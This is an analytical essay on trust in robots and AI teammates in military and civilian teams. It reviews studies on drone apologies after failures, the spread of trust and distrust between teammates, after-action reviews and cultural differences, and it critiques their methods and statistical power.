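Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, gave the same online task to 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel. Participants watched about five minutes of first-person video of a walk through two abandoned buildings, with a small drone scouting ahead. On each floor, the drone reported whether it had detected danger. It was right on the first floor. On the second, it reported no danger, but the participant came upon a thief or a smoking bomb. The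 mistake was startling, but it did no harm because the thief ran off and the bomb was a dud.

Half the participants then heard an apology, and the other half heard nothing. In one building, the drone blamed a faulty signal from its infrared camera and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." On the third floor, the drone gave new advice, and participants rated their trust before learning whether that advice was right. The table gives average trust on a six-point scale.

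| Group | Before the failure | After the failure | After the apology or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Military | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Civilians who heard the apology regained 0.80 points of trust, while those who heard nothing regained 0.34, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027). In the military group, the apology made no significant difference (p = 0.174). Soldiers' average trust still rose by 0.73 points after the failure, compared with 0.57 for civilians, but it is unclear whether the apology contributed to the soldiers' recovery.

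The experiment also tested a message with no emotional content. In one of the two buildings, the drone reported how certain it was, for example by saying it had found the area clear "with 70% certainty". Civilians trusted this drone 0.26 points more than the one that gave no percentages, and military participants trusted it 0.19 points more.

### Is the difference cultural?

In a debriefing, a few military participants suggested that the apology had not helped because people in the military often admit responsibility with phrases such as "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation", but rarely say "I am sorry". Kox and colleagues conclude that designers should adapt a machine's social behaviour to the organisation that will use it.

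However, the experiment doesn't establish that there is a difference between the groups to explain, because Kox and colleagues ran two separate studies and did not test the groups against each other. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is almost the same size in both.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of the two groups. Among civilians, the apology added 0.46 points to the recovery, with a standard error (a measure of how much chance could have affected the result) of about 0.20. If military ratings varied about as much as civilian ones, the apology changed the military group's recovery by about 0.28 points, but the written results don't give the direction. If the apology helped, the groups differ by only 0.18 points, with a standard error of about 0.29, and that difference could easily be due to chance. If it did harm, they differ by 0.74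 points, which would be much harder to attribute to chance.

Even if the difference between the groups is real, culture might not be the cause. The military participants were all men aged 20 to 49, while the civilians were aged 18 to 30 and nearly half were women. Military participants also answered the eight trust questions much more consistently (reliability of 0.94 versus 0.74), so the questionnaire may not have measured quite the same thing in both groups.

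The soldiers' debriefing remarks also don't fully explain why the apology seemed not to help them. The drone did what they called normal, since it said that its advice had been incorrect and gave the reason. If only "I am sorry" was out of place, the rest of the message should still have helped, unless the unfamiliar phrase undermined it. Kox and colleagues suggest that an apology may instead draw attention back to the mistake. But that should happen to civilians too, so it would not by itself explain why only civilians seemed to benefit.

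A better test would put soldiers and civilians of similar age and sex in one experiment. After an autonomous teammate made the same mistake with each participant, some would hear nothing, some would hear "I misjudged the situation", and some would hear that sentence followed by "I am sorry". If the cultural explanation is right, adding the apology should help restore trust among civilians but not soldiers. Researchers should also ask soldiers before the experiment how often people in their unit apologize. The apology should then work better on soldiers from units where apologies are common.

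Such a test would need many more people. If an apology really added 0.46 points for civilians and nothing for soldiers, a study with 129 participants would have about a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take roughly 390 people, and comparing several messages would take even more.

### How opinions of a machine spread

A soldier's trust also depends on what other people say about the machine. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, lists this among the most consistent findings of research since 2004. Gunners at Fort Carson, for example, distrusted a self-driving function that only the operators beside them had used.

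People don't seem to need a close relationship to influence each other's trust in autonomous systems. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compared pairs of friends with pairs of strangers. The 64 participants worked with two simulated drones, one more reliable than the other, and rated both the drones they had used and those they knew only through their partner. Partners influenced each other's trust in the drones in both groups. Friends trusted each other considerably more than strangers did, but they did not have a detectably greater influence on each other's trust in the drones.

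This fits poorly with the hearsay formula that Guo and colleagues proposed, which gives a teammate's rating more weight the more a person trusts that teammate. If a soldier trusts a friend at 0.9 and a stranger at 0.6, the formula gives the friend's opinion one and a half times as much weight. With only 32 pairs, the study could have missed a modest difference. But the formula also uses a single number for a teammate's loyalty and their judgment of drones, and a loyal friend can be a poor judge of drones.

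Interviews suggest that a teammate's trust or distrust in an AI can spread through a team when the others consider that teammate trustworthy. For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams where a human or AI teammate expressed trust or distrust in an AI teammate. In a platoon, an experienced operator's opinion might therefore spread further than a popular private's, though nobody in these studies had a rank.

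Distrust of an AI teammate seems to spread more easily than trust. *"If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To"* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this both within and between teams when 40 people flew simulated reconnaissance missions in linked teams of two people and an AI. Within a team, people formed opinions by working with the AI directly, while distrust spread between teams by word of mouth. Participants also favoured their own team when deciding whom to trust.

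For an army, this means a robot's failure in one squad could damage trust in robots among soldiers in other squads who never saw it. Those soldiers may also not hear that a mechanic fixed the fault the next day. But 40 people make only about ten pairs of linked teams, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Teammates who do not come to agree

Guo and colleagues prove that trust in their model settles after many interactions, but two people's trust can settle at different levels. Soldiers may therefore continue to differ in their trust even if they keep hearing each other's opinions.

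Suppose two soldiers use the same robot, which succeeds nine times in ten. The strict soldier gives a failure four times the weight of a success, while the lenient soldier weighs them equally. They trust each other at 0.90 and hear each other's rating of the robot after every task. The table shows where their trust in the robot settles, calculated with invented weights.

| Weight of hearsay | Strict soldier | Lenient soldier |
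|---|---|---|
| 0 (they never discuss it) | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Talking brings the soldiers' levels of trust in the robot closer together, but they nearly agree only when they give hearsay a lot of weight. Most of the change comes from the lenient soldier, who trusts the robot less after talking even though the robot has not changed.

Other models allow even less agreement. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee (2026) argue that because most studies last only hours or days, researchers have assumed that teammates' trust converges. In their computer model, trust did not converge but was "contingent", meaning that small disturbances could lead to very different end points. For example, two squads might start with the same opinion of the same type of robot. If one squad's robot gets stuck in front of its most talkative member and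 the other's gets stuck when nobody is looking, the squads could hold very different opinions a month later, even though the robots performed equally well.

If a squad that openly discusses mistakes regains trust in its robot and a more secretive squad does not, the difference may be due to an accident in the first week rather than to the squads' norms. Researchers would need to compare many squads of each kind to tell.

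Differences in trust within a squad could also affect its decisions. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush (2023), in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, use "dispersion" for how much team members differ in their trust. A squad's average trust in a robot is 5 out of 7 if every soldier rates it 5, or if half rate it 7 and half rate it 3. In the second case, half the squad may want to act on the robot's report while the other half wants to send a scout. Nols and colleagues cite research on all-human teams in which wide differences in trust hurt performance.

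Nols and colleagues also propose that psychological safety could limit the harm. Psychological safety is team members' shared sense that they can ask questions, admit mistakes or disagree without the others punishing or embarrassing them. A soldier who distrusts the robot could then explain what he saw, and the others might learn about a real fault. Otherwise, he may keep quiet and go on distrusting it. A study of human teams supports the general idea, since conflict over the task did less harm in teams with more psychological safety. But Nols and colleagues present no data on teams that include machines.

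### Reporting failures and forgiving them

A unit's norms could affect trust by determining which failures people hear about and how much those failures count against the machine.

Suppose a robot fails on 10 of 50 supply runs. In one company, soldiers report nine of the failures, so the commander sees a success rate of 82 percent, close to the true 80 percent. In another company, soldiers expect blame for anything that goes wrong with the robot and report only three. Their commander sees a success rate of 94 percent and may send the robot on a job it cannot do safely. She would trust the robot more than the other commander would, but only because people had hidden failures from her.

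Forgiveness works differently, because soldiers may all know about all ten failures and still disagree about how serious they are. A unit that treats each failure as a normal part of fielding new equipment will probably keep more trust in the robot than one that treats each as proof that it is useless. Whether the forgiving unit is right depends on what caused the failures and whether anyone has fixed those causes.

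An autonomous teammate might make people less willing to speak openly. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) describes civilian workplaces that added a shared AI agent to their team chats. One participant felt that the agent's presence undercut the candid conversation they had tried to encourage. Another suspected that the team was using the chat less, and some people set up private chats without the agent, including for sensitive subjects such as hiring. These are a few people's accounts of office software, but a robot that records sound could have a similar effect on soldiers who want to complain about it or about the lieutenant who insists on using it.

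Group norms can persist when a group includes an AI member, at least in an experimental game. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played in groups and believed either that all the other members were human or that one was an AI. Their ratings of trust, fairness, cohesion and pressure to follow the group's norms were mostly similar in both kinds of group. In groups with a supposed AI, people who felt more trust and more of this pressure also cooperated more.

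People in those groups reported trying slightly less hard to match what the others expected of them, but this was the only clear difference among several questions and could be due to chance. Most said they would not blame the AI for failures. This is a kind of forgiveness, but they may have thought that blame did not apply to the AI, since they saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. The players were also anonymous and saw only combined feedback about their group, whereas soldiers who break a norm have to face their squad afterward.

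### Commanders, training and after-action reviews

Commanders have more power than most managers to set such norms. The Buccino Leadership Institute argues that leaders decide who and what their unit trusts, and that soldiers will see robots as distractions if their leaders take no interest in the robots. It recommends low-risk training, repeated exposure to the robots, and planning for failure so that soldiers understand what went wrong and how to recover.

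This argument comes from a leadership magazine and is supported by general research on trust, but it doesn't compare units under different leaders. Some of its advice could backfire. The article urges leaders to consistently tell soldiers that robots are part of the team, not tools to discard when they become inconvenient. A private who hears this every morning may hesitate to report that the robot nearly hit him. To avoid this, a commander could praise soldiers who report faults and treat their reports as part of looking after the team.

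The evidence on training is stronger. In the earlier drone experiment, trust held up better in crews whose training had prepared them for the software pilot's failures. Instructors can therefore influence how people react to failures, at least over one afternoon, but the experiment doesn't show that the crews developed a shared norm, since each member may just have known what to expect.

In the F-16 study, which drew on real service, pilots said that an automatic takeover did not damage anyone's reputation. This forgiving attitude may have made them more willing to leave the system on and talk about what it did, but the study did not compare them with a squadron that had a harsher attitude.

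After-action reviews are an obvious place to deal with a robot's failures, because soldiers already use them to discuss what went wrong. To keep teammates' trust from diverging, Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs and displays that show everyone the same information about the automation, but they haven't tested either idea. At Fort Carson, reviews showed that soldiers were unsure how safe and reliable the vehicles were. That makes reviews useful to researchers, but nobody measured whether taking part in them changed the soldiers' trust.

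An after-action review might help repair trust by changing what soldiers believe caused a failure. In *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, an Army-funded doctoral thesis, Harris (2023) had people read about an AI teammate that broke its team's trust and then either apologised or denied wrongdoing. Readers were more likely to see the cause as lasting when the AI denied wrongdoing. A review could similarly persuade a squad that a fault was temporary, though ideally only when that was true. Harris also tried to test trust repair in live teams, with a hidden person playing the AI, but the sample was too small to support any conclusion.

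Rank could make a review less useful. If the platoon leader begins by saying that the robot did well, soldiers who saw it fail may keep quiet. If he begins by complaining about it, distrust may spread to soldiers who have had no trouble with it. As a simple precaution, soldiers could privately write down what the robot did and how much they trust it before anyone speaks. The person running the review could then read out the robot's log so that everyone starts the discussion with the same facts.

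An army could test this by randomly assigning squads to two kinds of review after the same staged failure. Some squads would go through the robot's log together and agree on when to use it next time. The others would hold their usual review and receive the same technical information in writing. Soldiers would privately rate their trust in the robot before the review, after it and a week later. A good review should lower trust only in the conditions where the robot is likely to fail again. It might also reduce disagreement within the squad, but that would be an improvement only if the view they agreed on was accurate.

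### Nations, services and units

Armies from different countries often work together, so national culture could also matter. Much of the cross-national research comes from Shih-Yi Chien, Michael Lewis and their colleagues, who compare the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. They chose these countries to represent what psychologists call dignity, face and honour cultures. In broad terms, people in a dignity culture see worth as belonging to the individual. In a face culture, a person's worth depends more on others' respect for their place in the social order. In an honour culture, people must also defend their reputation against insults.

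Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, describe their experiments as the first to study how trust in automation changes over time across cultures. They measured trust with a questionnaire validated for comparing cultures. Without that validation, scores could differ between countries just because people in one country choose the ends of a rating scale more often.

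In a later experiment, 120 people from each country worked with software that planned routes. One version highlighted conflicts between paths and left the person to fix them. Another detected conflicts and asked for permission to reroute. A third did both, so people could see the conflict behind each request. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, report the cultural differences they had predicted. They also propose that people decide whether to use automation mainly based on what they can see of its reasoning, and rely on trust when they can't see enough.

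If this is right, a multinational unit could reduce the effect of cultural differences by showing all its members the reasons for a robot's proposed change of course. This is an inference from route-planning software, and soldiers under fire may have no time to look at the reasons.

The comparison between countries has the same weakness as the one between civilians and soldiers. Chien and colleagues had no validated way to measure how closely each participant followed their country's cultural pattern, so they compared whole groups of students. They acknowledge that the groups may have differed in other ways, such as computer skills or experience with automation. The studies also cover trust in automation and its use, but not the repair of trust, so they don't show whether a machine's apology works better in Taiwan than in Turkey.

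The civilian-military experiment cannot show whether services or ranks differ, because Kox and colleagues analysed all their military participants as one group. Participants who were generally more inclined to trust automation rated the drone higher at the start, with correlations of 0.40 for the drone that gave percentages and 0.28 for the other. Soldiers who serve together and share the same norms may therefore still react differently to the same robot.

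Comparing units is harder than comparing individuals, because soldiers in a squad share a leader and a robot and hear many of the same rumors. If 30 percent of the variation in trust lies between squads, 60 soldiers in ten squads of six provide about as much information about a difference between squads as 24 unrelated soldiers would. Comparing one Army company with one Marine company would be even less informative, because researchers could not separate the effects of each service's culture from those of the two commanders' habits. Researchers would need several companies from each service, with similar robots and missions.
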